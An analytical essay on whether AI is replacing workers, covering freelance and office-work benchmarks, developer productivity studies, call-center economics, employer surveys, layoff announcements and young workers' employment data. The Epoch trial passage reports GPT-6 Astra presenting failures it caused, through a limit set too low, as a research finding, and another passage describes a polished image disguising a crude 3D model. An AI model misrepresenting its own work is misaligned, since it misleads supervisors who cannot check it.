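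Clients can do better by choosing which projects to give to AI agents. The early agents' successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and other images, report writing and data retrieval, so a client who needed only sound effects would have had a much higher success rate than average. Agents are also more worth trying on expensive projects than on cheap ones, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer. An attempt that costs $150 makes sense for a $2,000 project even with a 15.8 percent chance of success.

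Mazeika and colleagues devised a cost measure called "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if the client uses the cheapest successful method, human or AI, for each one. This overstates the saving because it excludes the money spent on failed attempts and on finding out that they failed. A client could achieve it only by knowing in advance which projects the AI would get right.

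Checking whether AI's work is acceptable can be laborious. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no textures. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI agent as the judge, but it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent. The cost of checking this kind of work, c, is therefore still a human wage.

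The test has little to do with Hinton's call centers, because it leaves out work that involves talking to clients. It also leaves out back-end programming, one of AI's strengths. And Fable 5 is no longer Anthropic's best model, so 15.8 percent probably underestimates what AI can do now.

### Office work

AI does much better on GDPval, a test OpenAI published in September 2025. OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to supply tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with an expert's without knowing which was which. In the first round, they judged the best model's work to be at least as good as the expert's a little under half of the time.

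Models released in 2026 score far higher. The data company Mercor lists scores of 85.6 percent for Opus 5 and 78.6 percent for Fable 5 on OpenAI's public tasks. On Mercor's own extension of the test, the same models score 62.9 and 65.3 percent. All five models at the top of Mercor's list lose between 13 and 27 points, and Fable 5 moves from last of the five to first. Mercor's tasks may simply be harder. But developers have had a year to tune their models to the public ones, and the change in order suggests that this explains part of the gap. (Mercor sells data and tests to AI developers, so it benefits if they distrust the public version.)

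GDPval tests whether AI can replace a worker on a task after somebody has written clear instructions and gathered the files. Much of an office job is working out what the task is. Brand and Burnham (2026) therefore concluded in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could automate digital professions from end to end.

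Scores drop sharply when the AI has to find the relevant information itself. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test that simulates projects lasting several weeks and spreads the relevant facts across thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Fable 5, the best-performing model at the time, met every requirement on 3 percent of the 91 tasks.

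The research group Epoch AI ran a smaller trial on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Staff graded the output by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models in October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put Fable 5.2 at 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra at 65 percent. None of the six models tested in November met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

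Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every October submission if a colleague had handed it in, and the requirements the submissions missed tend to be the hard ones. A score of 82 percent therefore doesn't mean Epoch could save 82 percent of the wages. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing, which a supervisor who didn't know the subject might have believed.

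However, the trial's design hides AI's successes. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready. The trial is good evidence that AI can't yet replace Epoch's researchers, but it gives little indication of how much of their work AI has already taken over.

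### Developers told to double their output

Employers have spent the most on AI in software, which also has the best field data. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told its developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that it accepts) per developer, and put no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools.

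They reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months for developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their sample covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Their main estimate is that AI, at April 2026 levels of use, raised a developer's output by 46 percent. Other methods gave an average effect of adopting AI of 14 to 42 percent, and the lower estimates were not clearly different from zero.

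The developers don't seem to have padded their numbers, since their pull requests got larger and the share that colleagues later had to undo did not rise. But reviewing became a bottleneck. Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle, and the share reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent as AI reviewers took over much of the checking. In the formula's terms, the company kept c down partly by checking less. If the unchecked code has faults, some of the cost will come later.

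This study measures how much AI helps workers produce, and it shows no sign of a shrinking workforce. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while pull requests per developer rose to about 2.1 times, so about 50% more people were submitting code. Some of them were probably managers who had written little code before AI made it easier.

He and colleagues also recorded spending on Claude Code, which rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or from about $1.60 to $19 per pull request. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, $856 is about 6 percent of that. A 46 percent increase in output would otherwise have required another $6,900 of developers' time, so the AI cost about 12 percent as much as the developers' time would have. With the lowest estimate of the effect, a 14 percent increase, it cost about 40 percent as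 much. Both figures leave out the cost of the extra reviewing and of the company's other AI tools.

At those prices AI is cheaper than hiring. However, the bill grew twentyfold in nine months, while pull requests per developer grew only about 1.7 times. Another twentyfold increase would take the bill to about $17,000 a month, more than the developer costs. An employer with no spending limit could reach that point quickly unless its managers started asking what they were getting for the extra tokens.

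### More code, few more releases

A pull request is only a step towards finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Using all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180 percent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 percent, and the number of software releases by 30 percent.

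Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can stand in for another, and 0.25 is low. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows what it implies:

output = (0.5 × code^−3 + 0.5 × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

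The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If code and human effort both start at 1, so does output. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26 percent. The same bottleneck limits job cuts. A company that kept output constant could reduce the human effort at this stage by at most 21 percent, however much code the AI wrote.

The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. Neither explanation supports the argument that cheaper software will create enough demand to keep every developer busy, although the data exclude software that companies write for themselves.

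This study also looks at augmentation, and its results are a problem for both sides. AI that leaves so much work to people can't easily replace them. But a company that pays for 180 percent more coding activity and gets only 30 percent more releases has much less new income to pay the AI seller than the increase in coding would suggest. If augmentation keeps falling short in this way, that would partly support Hinton's view that it can't pay for the data centers.

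### Customer service

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known field study of call-center work, is also about augmentation. It studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and the agents decided whether to use them. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour. Newer and less skilled agents improved the most, while the best agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly.

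If customers have the same number of problems, a 15 percent productivity gain lets the company handle them with 13 percent fewer agents. That is a loss of jobs, but far from Hinton's "AI will replace all of them". However, the assistant used a model from before ChatGPT, so the study doesn't show what AI could do in a call center now.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, AI came closer to replacing workers. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 percent more job offers and were more likely to stay for at least a month. AI can evidently hold a structured phone conversation well enough for a business to rely on it. Human recruiters still made all the hiring decisions,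 so the AI took over only part of their job.

By this formula, replacing workers appears to save money, but not a spectacular amount. An agent who earns $10,000 a year costs about $5 an hour, or 50 cents for a six-minute conversation. Suppose the AI reads 25,000 tokens and writes 1,000 per conversation. At Opus 5.5's prices of $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, that costs 12 cents. If the AI solves 60 percent of the problems, each solved problem costs 20 cents, which is 40 percent of the agent's wages for one conversation. For an agent who earns $40,000 a year, it would be 10 percent.

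These costs cover only text, and a vendor would add its own margin. They also leave out checking, because companies don't pay anyone to read each reply before the customer sees it, which leaves the checking to the customer. A customer who gets a wrong answer loses time and may take their business elsewhere, and the token price includes neither loss. Companies can therefore replace call center workers cheaply, but they can easily overestimate how much they save.

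### From a task to a post

Even when AI does a task well and cheaply, the employer may not be able to cut a post. If AI takes over 30 percent of the work of ten clerks who all do the same job, the company can pool what is left and manage with seven. A small firm with one bookkeeper still needs that person for the other 70 percent, and can reduce the hours only if the bookkeeper agrees to work part-time. The remaining work, such as answering a client's question or deciding whether an invoice looks wrong, may also have to be done at a particular moment. Somebody also has to check the AI's output, and at Epoch that takes a researcher who could have done the work themselves.

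Pooling is easiest in large departments where many people do the same work, such as call centers and claims offices. None of the tests above measured whether an employer cut any jobs. The Remote Labor Index comes closest, because a client who accepts the AI's project has no reason to pay the freelancer for it. Freelancers don't have the job protection that employees have, so AI may affect them first.

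The cost comparisons also go out of date quickly. The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reported that Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on a general test of intelligence while costing $2.03 per test task instead of $2.75. Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think that many tasks already can't justify paying for the best model, Fable 5.2. But customers can often get the same performance from a cheaper model a few months later.

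Improvements in success rate and price also compound. If a new model succeeded on twice as many freelance projects as Fable 5 at half the cost per attempt, the cost per accepted project, excluding checking, would fall from $949 to $237. That is well below the freelancers' average of $633, though half of their projects would still be cheaper.

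## What employers report and whom they lay off

An employer can find that AI does a task well and cheaply and still keep all its staff. Researchers have therefore asked employers whether AI has led them to employ fewer people, which is link 5 from the perspective of the companies that buy AI.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked employers about this most directly in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Near the end of 2025, they surveyed 734 US finance executives on how much AI had changed their company's total employment that year and how much they expected it to change employment in 2026. The average answer for 2025 was a fall of 0.01 percent, almost nothing. For 2026, companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to shrink their workforce by 0.7 percent, while smaller companies expected a very slight increase. Half of all the companies wrote that AI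 would not replace any roles.

Scaled up to the whole US economy, the answers imply a loss of about 502,000 jobs in 2026, just under 0.4 percent of the total, with a margin of error from 262,000 to 741,000. About three quarters of the losses would be in finance and high-skill services.

Job losses on that scale would not pay for many data centers. At $80,000 a job, 502,000 jobs cost employers about $40 billion a year. If AI costs a quarter to a half as much as the workers, AI sellers would collect $10 billion to $20 billion of that. OpenAI and Anthropic alone already have sales of about $100 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because those sales are worldwide and the survey leaves out freelancers and foreign call centers. But if the executives are anywhere near right, most AI revenue in 2026 comes from something other than smaller American payrolls. Even the weak version of Hinton's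 claim would then describe the present poorly, though he was talking about how the companies will eventually get their money back.

The executives' answers also suggest that companies gain more from AI by augmenting workers than by replacing them. Baslandze and colleagues found that gains in revenue per employee were associated with new products and better customer service, but not reliably with cutting labor costs, although cost-cutting mattered somewhat more at large companies. But the median large company expected to spend only $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median small one $357. For augmentation alone to bring in JPMorgan's $650 billion, AI sellers would need about $850 for each employee earning $80,000 worldwide.

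### Bigger companies, bigger cuts

The US Census Bureau surveys far more companies, but its questions are less precise. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses AI questions that about 117,000 businesses answered between November 2025 and early 2026, with a response rate of around 10 percent. Two thirds of the businesses that used AI said they used it only to augment tasks. Among those that had replaced tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number.

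About 18 percent of firms used AI, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the share with AI-related job cuts at just 2 percent. These shares are a poor guide to the number of jobs affected, because a bakery counts as much as a bank with 50,000 employees. Weighted by employment, the share of firms using AI rises to 32 percent. Firms that used AI in more parts of the business, and spent more on it, were more likely to report cutting jobs. After Bonney and colleagues accounted for both factors, employees' own use of AI was not significantly linked to job cuts. Giving employees AI tools therefore seems to have little effect on headcount, but reorganizing a department around AI may have more.

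The Census figures also exaggerate how fast AI has spread. In mid-2025 about 9 percent of firms said they used it. In November, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". A plumber who has ChatGPT write his advertisements might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Under the new wording, use has grown slowly, ranging between 17 and 20 percent from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed reports just over 21 percent for the second quarter.

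Employees also see a difference between large and small organizations. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* describes a Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees in February 2026. Where the employer had adopted AI, 34 percent of employees said its workforce was expanding and 23 percent said it was shrinking. Where the employer hadn't, the figures were 28 and 16 percent. Both expansion and shrinkage were reported more often at employers with AI, but the gap between them was almost the same.

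In organizations with 10,000 or more employees, however, employees of those that had adopted AI reported shrinking slightly more often than growth (33 percent to 30 percent). At those that hadn't, 36 percent reported growth and 23 percent reported shrinking. AI may not be the reason, since large companies that adopt it early are disproportionately in technology and finance, and many of them overhired during the pandemic. Still, the finance executives and the employees Gallup surveyed both place the cuts in big organizations, where many people do similar work and an employer can most easily combine the work that AI leaves for people.

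### Employers expect more than they get

McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of business in May and June about profits as well as jobs (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Only 37 percent attributed any of their organization's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier, although 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive.

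In the 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents at organizations using AI expected AI to reduce their total workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14 percent reported that it had, while 8 percent reported an increase and two thirds saw little or no change. The two surveys mostly reached different people, but the 552 who answered both showed the same pattern. In the 2026 survey, 39 percent expected a reduction in the coming year.

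This is useful evidence on link 6. Many buyers evidently expect to need fewer people, so sellers who promise to replace labor are right about what their customers want. But sellers should be careful about basing revenue forecasts on their customers' plans, because last year's expectations were more than twice as high as the results. Other buyers are less enthusiastic. In a global survey of businesses by S&P Global (2026), the balance of opinion on how AI investment would affect employment in the year ahead was only slightly negative, at −2 points.

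Tinkoff and colleagues also found a source of revenue for AI companies that Hinton didn't mention. Nearly a third of respondents said their organization had decided against buying some piece of software because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. The AI seller is then paid from the customer's software budget, and the customer doesn't have to lay anyone off. The software company that lost the sale might lay people off, but it would probably give weak sales as the reason.

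### A delegated task is not a lost job

AI developers can observe how people use their products, so their data don't depend on executives' guesses. Anthropic's count put automated use at 77 percent of what businesses did with Claude through its programming interface in September 2025. By February 2026, according to Anthropic's March 2026 report, augmentation, in which the user works through the task with Claude, made up a larger share of use both there and in the Claude app. The marketing news site PPC Land puts augmentation at 53 percent of use in the app, up from 52 percent in November, and attributes a sharp fall in automation among interface customers to a change in how workflows were classified. These changes are weak evidence of a trend.

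The choice of product makes a much bigger difference. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared how people wrote blog posts or articles in its chat and office apps with how they did so in Claude Code, its coding agent. The median chat took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session for a blog post took one instruction. As customers move from chatbots to agents, they will probably delegate more, whether or not they cut staff.

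Even complete delegation doesn't mean that anyone has lost a job. The person who delegates an article to Claude has other work to do, and may never have had the money to hire a writer. Around 35 percent of weekday conversations in the chat and office apps are personal, so they involve no employer. Augmentation can also reduce the number of workers a company needs. The call-center assistant that suggested replies to human agents would count as augmentation, but it would have let the company handle the same number of problems with 13 percent fewer agents.

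Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 of its users and found that those who delegated the most work to AI were the most optimistic about their own pay and job prospects. Programmers and managers make up much of the sample, and people already enthusiastic about AI may delegate more to it. Respondents were less optimistic about junior colleagues, and over a third thought a junior colleague had more than a 60 percent chance of losing their job within a year.

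Saved time is also hard to turn into a saved salary. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 9 percent of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week. This group accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Eight hours is a fifth of a normal week, so five such people together save the hours of one full-time job. If they are five claims clerks, the employer can manage with four. But the savings rise steeply with education and seniority, so the five are more likely to be, say, a lawyer, two managers, an engineer and an analyst, who can't easily take over one another's work.

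Gallup's later figures support the same conclusion. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users of AI spend less time writing and searching for information. Many office jobs include these activities, but very few consist entirely of them.

### Counting the cuts that companies blame on AI

Some employers say they are cutting jobs because of AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the cuts that US-based employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the total for January to November 2026 at 692,510, down 41 percent from a year earlier. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of these cuts, or 21 percent. That number is up 160 percent, as the Chinese finance site CFi.CN relays in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The AI cuts average about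 13,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month.

Skeptics call many of these announcements *AI washing*, meaning that a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because replacing people with AI sounds better than admitting to weak sales or careless hiring. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) made this objection in October, arguing that labor data did not support the employers' explanation.

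The monthly figures give the skeptics some support. In November, employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts, more than 16 times as many as in October. AI's ability to do people's jobs did not improve that much in a month, so a handful of large companies probably happened to announce their plans at the same time. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that the companies citing AI now include insurers and makers of consumer products (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). That might mean that AI is spreading to new industries, or that companies in more industries are using it as an excuse for layoffs.

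In 2026, job cuts attributed to AI rose while other cuts fell, as they would if companies were merely relabeling ordinary layoffs. But much of the fall has nothing to do with AI, since government cuts alone dropped from almost 300,000 to 23,794. Companies may also have reasons to keep quiet about AI, because replacing people with software upsets employees and politicians.

An employer that cites AI should be able to name the work that AI is changing. Human Resources Director attributes this sensible test to Challenger's firm and Lightcast, a labor market analytics company.

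### AI that did the work and AI that might

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, passes that test. In early 2024 it introduced a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's models, and by late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents. Many of the agents it replaced would have worked for outside contractors, so they would not appear in Klarna's headcount. That headcount also fell, from about 5,500 in 2022 to about 2,900, mostly because Klarna stopped replacing people who left.

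In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and the company began hiring some human agents again. It rehired only a few, and it kept giving the assistant more work. Klarna is about the closest real case to Hinton's call center, but it sold shares to the public in 2025 and had good reason to advertise its efficiency.

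Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI agents had allowed the company to reduce its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of these people into other jobs, including sales, so the reduction did not put 4,000 people out of work. AI very likely took over some of the work, but the number deserves suspicion because Salesforce sells these agents and can use it to advertise them.

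The layoffs at Block, the American company behind Cash App, are evidence only that it expects AI to replace workers. In February 2026 its co-founder Jack Dorsey announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs, saying that AI tools let much smaller teams do more. He predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The share price jumped. But Block had grown from about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 to about 13,000 four years later, so it may have had more staff than it needed regardless of AI. It is also unlikely that AI was already doing two fifths of the company's work when the cuts were announced.

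Procter & Gamble, which makes household products, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, Blumenfeld reports. The company has identified the work to be automated, but most of the automation has yet to happen, and some of it may be factory machinery. If so, much of the money would go to the makers of robots and conveyor belts, and little to the owners of data centers. The insurer Allstate is closer to what Hinton has in mind. It is pursuing AI efficiency projects and plans to reduce its staff, according to CFi.CN.

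Amazon is the hardest case to classify. In October 2025 it announced 14,000 layoffs, largely in middle management, four months after Andy Jassy predicted in a memo that AI would shrink its corporate workforce. Ma reported that Jassy attributed the layoffs to "culture". He told investors that Amazon had added too many layers of management as it grew, and that neither money nor, for now, AI was the reason for the cuts. Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs in January 2026, bringing the total to 30,000, nearly a tenth of its corporate staff.

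Amazon has not identified any work that AI took over from these people, and AI has not been shown to do middle management well. The June memo makes it plausible that Amazon was reorganizing ahead of savings it expected. Jassy's explanation may also be true. Either way, 30,000 job cuts at the largest spender on data centers are poor evidence that its customers are replacing workers with the AI those data centers run.

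### When payroll pays for data centers

Meta gave a different explanation for its 2026 layoffs. In April it told employees it would cut about a tenth of its staff, roughly 8,000 people, partly to offset its other investments. Data centers and chips are by far the largest of these.

A cut like this connects capex to jobs without relying on links 2 to 5. The company needs cash for chips, and payroll is one of the few large costs it can reduce quickly. It would have the same reason to cut payroll even if AI could do none of the dismissed workers' tasks. Lower payroll also protects reported profits as depreciation rises, because the cost of servers is spread over several years and each year of building adds more.

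The savings are small compared with the spending. The table assumes that each job costs $400,000 a year at Meta, where pay is very high, and $200,000 elsewhere. The capital charge assumes the same mix of assets as before, which gives about $190 billion a year for each trillion dollars. The last row compares all the job cuts that US technology companies announced from January to November 2026 with the capex of the four hyperscalers, though most of the four played no part in most of those cuts.

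| Cuts | Posts | Yearly saving | Share of 2026 capex | Share of the yearly capital charge on that capex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, October 2025 and January 2026 | 30,000 | $6 billion | 3% | 14% |
| Meta, 2026 | 8,000 | $3.2 billion | 2% | 12% |
| All US technology companies | 178,450 | $36 billion | 5% | 26% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, since a company saves the wages every year but buys the servers once. It also favors the savings, because each further year of building adds another capital charge, while a company can cut each post only once. To cover the charge on its 2026 capex from payroll alone, Meta would have to dismiss about 67,000 people, most of the staff it had before the layoffs.

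Payroll cuts can ease a shortage of cash, but the companies still need customers. Hinton's argument is about what those customers will pay for. Meta's layoffs don't support that argument, although they do show that AI spending can lead to job cuts. The layoffs would probably continue if the bet failed, because a company with unused data centers and lenders to repay would need the savings even more.

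Buyers of AI have less reason to cut staff to pay for it. Their bills are mostly small, and buyers who find the bills too large can use less AI. About a fifth of respondents to McKinsey's survey said operating costs had already constrained their organization's use of AI.

### Jobs that nobody announces

Layoff announcements can show that a company plans to employ fewer people and what reason it chooses to give, but companies can also shrink without announcing anything. If a tenth of a company's staff leave each year, it can shrink by 0.4 percent, the fall that the finance executives expected across the economy, by leaving one vacancy in 25 unfilled. The company wouldn't announce that, so Challenger's firm wouldn't count it.

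Surveys can pick up such decisions if executives know about them and answer honestly. They are good evidence of what employers intend, but the gap between 32 and 14 percent in McKinsey's results shows why intentions shouldn't be treated as outcomes. Even reports about the past involve some guesswork, because executives have to estimate how many people their company would have employed without AI.

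Executives can't report how their company's use of AI affects jobs at other companies. Suppose an insurer uses AI to cut its prices and takes customers from a rival. The insurer keeps all ten of its clerks, but the rival lays off five. The first insurer would truthfully tell the Census Bureau that AI had not reduced its workforce. The rival, which might not use AI, would attribute its layoffs to lost business.

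## What employment statistics show

Payroll records and household surveys can pick up job losses that no executive would report. But they rarely show why a job disappeared, so economists compare occupations. If employers are replacing workers with AI, employment should have grown more slowly in occupations whose work AI can do than in those whose work it can't.

### Comparing occupations

The usual study starts by ranking occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI. Many studies use a ranking that Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors published in 2024. They took lists of tasks from a US government database of occupations, and had people and GPT-4 separately judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. An occupation's score is

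exposure = share of tasks a language model alone could speed up + ½ × share that would also need extra software

Researchers then compare how employment has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT:

estimated effect = growth in exposed occupations − growth in less exposed occupations

Some studies also make this comparison within each company, month by month. If a retailer has a bad year and cuts every department by a tenth, the gap between its exposed and less exposed staff doesn't change, so the bad year won't look like an effect of AI.

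A high exposure score doesn't mean that AI replaces anybody, because employers, like the insurer, can either cut staff or produce more. The comparison can also exaggerate losses. If a graduate takes a hotel job instead of a programming job, the exposed group has one fewer worker and the other group has one more, so the gap grows by two jobs even though total employment hasn't changed.

### Young workers on American payrolls

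The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and updated a year later. It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

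Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement. Employment rose by about 6 percent across the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large fall in their employment hardly changes the total.

The most useful result for link 5 comes from a second ranking of occupations, based on whether Anthropic classes people's requests to Claude as automation or augmentation. For each standard deviation of additional automation in an occupation, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percent. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young people's employment, and was associated with a gain of about 2 percent for workers aged 41 to 49. It would be odd for the decline to follow this distinction so closely if AI had nothing to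 do with it.

Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations also fell furthest, by about 19 percent, in the states where people use Claude most. AI may have contributed to that drop, but those states differ from the rest in many other ways.

### Interest rates and other suspects

Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, and several other things have happened to office jobs since 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March of that year, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI diagnosis flawed, and other researchers have taken up their suggestion that interest rates could explain the pattern. (Millet is Google's chief economist, and ADP supports the Stanford lab where Brynjolfsson works, so both sides have connections worth knowing about.)

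Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest rate explanation by adding each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates to their calculation. Sensitivity to rates can differ from exposure to AI. Construction workers, for example, are very sensitive to interest rates but hardly exposed to AI. The adjustment barely changed the relative decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed fifth, which went from 17.9 percentage points to 17.8. However, the sensitivity measure relies on interest rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss what higher rates did to software and consulting firms. A better argument against the explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall.

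Overhiring explains part of the decline, but apparently not the part since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level.

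A change in US tax law also made software development more expensive in 2022, because companies could no longer deduct its full cost immediately. If this had caused the gap, excluding technology companies or computer jobs from the sample should shrink it a lot, but the gap barely shrinks.

Offshoring and remote work are harder to rule out. Jobs that people can do from home are easier to move abroad, and beginners learn less when their colleagues aren't in the room. Controlling for remote work reduces the estimate only to about 15 points, and the pattern also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller. But Lambert and Schindler, using job postings and online professional profiles, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI.

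The estimate changes most when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of each occupation's workers who have a college degree. It falls by half, to about 9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −20 to +1. It is unclear whether they should use this control. If the pandemic damaged the education of recent graduates, the smaller estimate is better. But if AI is good at what colleges teach, the control removes part of AI's effect.

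ADP's clients in the sample are also larger than the average employer and have more jobs exposed to AI. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers reached 13 percentage points in the ADP data, but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap was similar in both sources for professional, information and financial services, at over 20 points, but differed for education, health and government. The effect looks real in office work, but the 19 percent figure can't be generalized to the whole country.

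### Fewer hires, few extra layoffs

Employers seem to have reduced employment in exposed jobs mostly by hiring fewer people. In the ADP data, young workers in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, and the employment gap came from reduced hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reached a similar conclusion. It found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people are taking longer to find new jobs, not because they are losing jobs faster.

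Economists at the Dallas Fed also ruled out layoffs, but they traced the fall in young people's employment to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce. The two findings are compatible because a student who goes directly from college to work never counts as unemployed. The missing first jobs therefore appear in employment figures, while unemployment figures reflect the longer searches.

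California may be an exception. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks unemployment insurance claims. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe its results as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees.

Counting hires can give a different picture of AI's effect on work than counting jobs, as French data show. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the French central bank, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and companies that used AI intensively did not employ significantly fewer people than other companies.

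Employers who cut jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled can shrink only as fast as people leave, so the losses take years to add up. Most of the people who lose out are those who were never hired.

### Studies that find little or nothing

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, when they thought employers might be using enough AI to affect it. They used the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

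*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent for new graduates with the most exposed degrees, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries.

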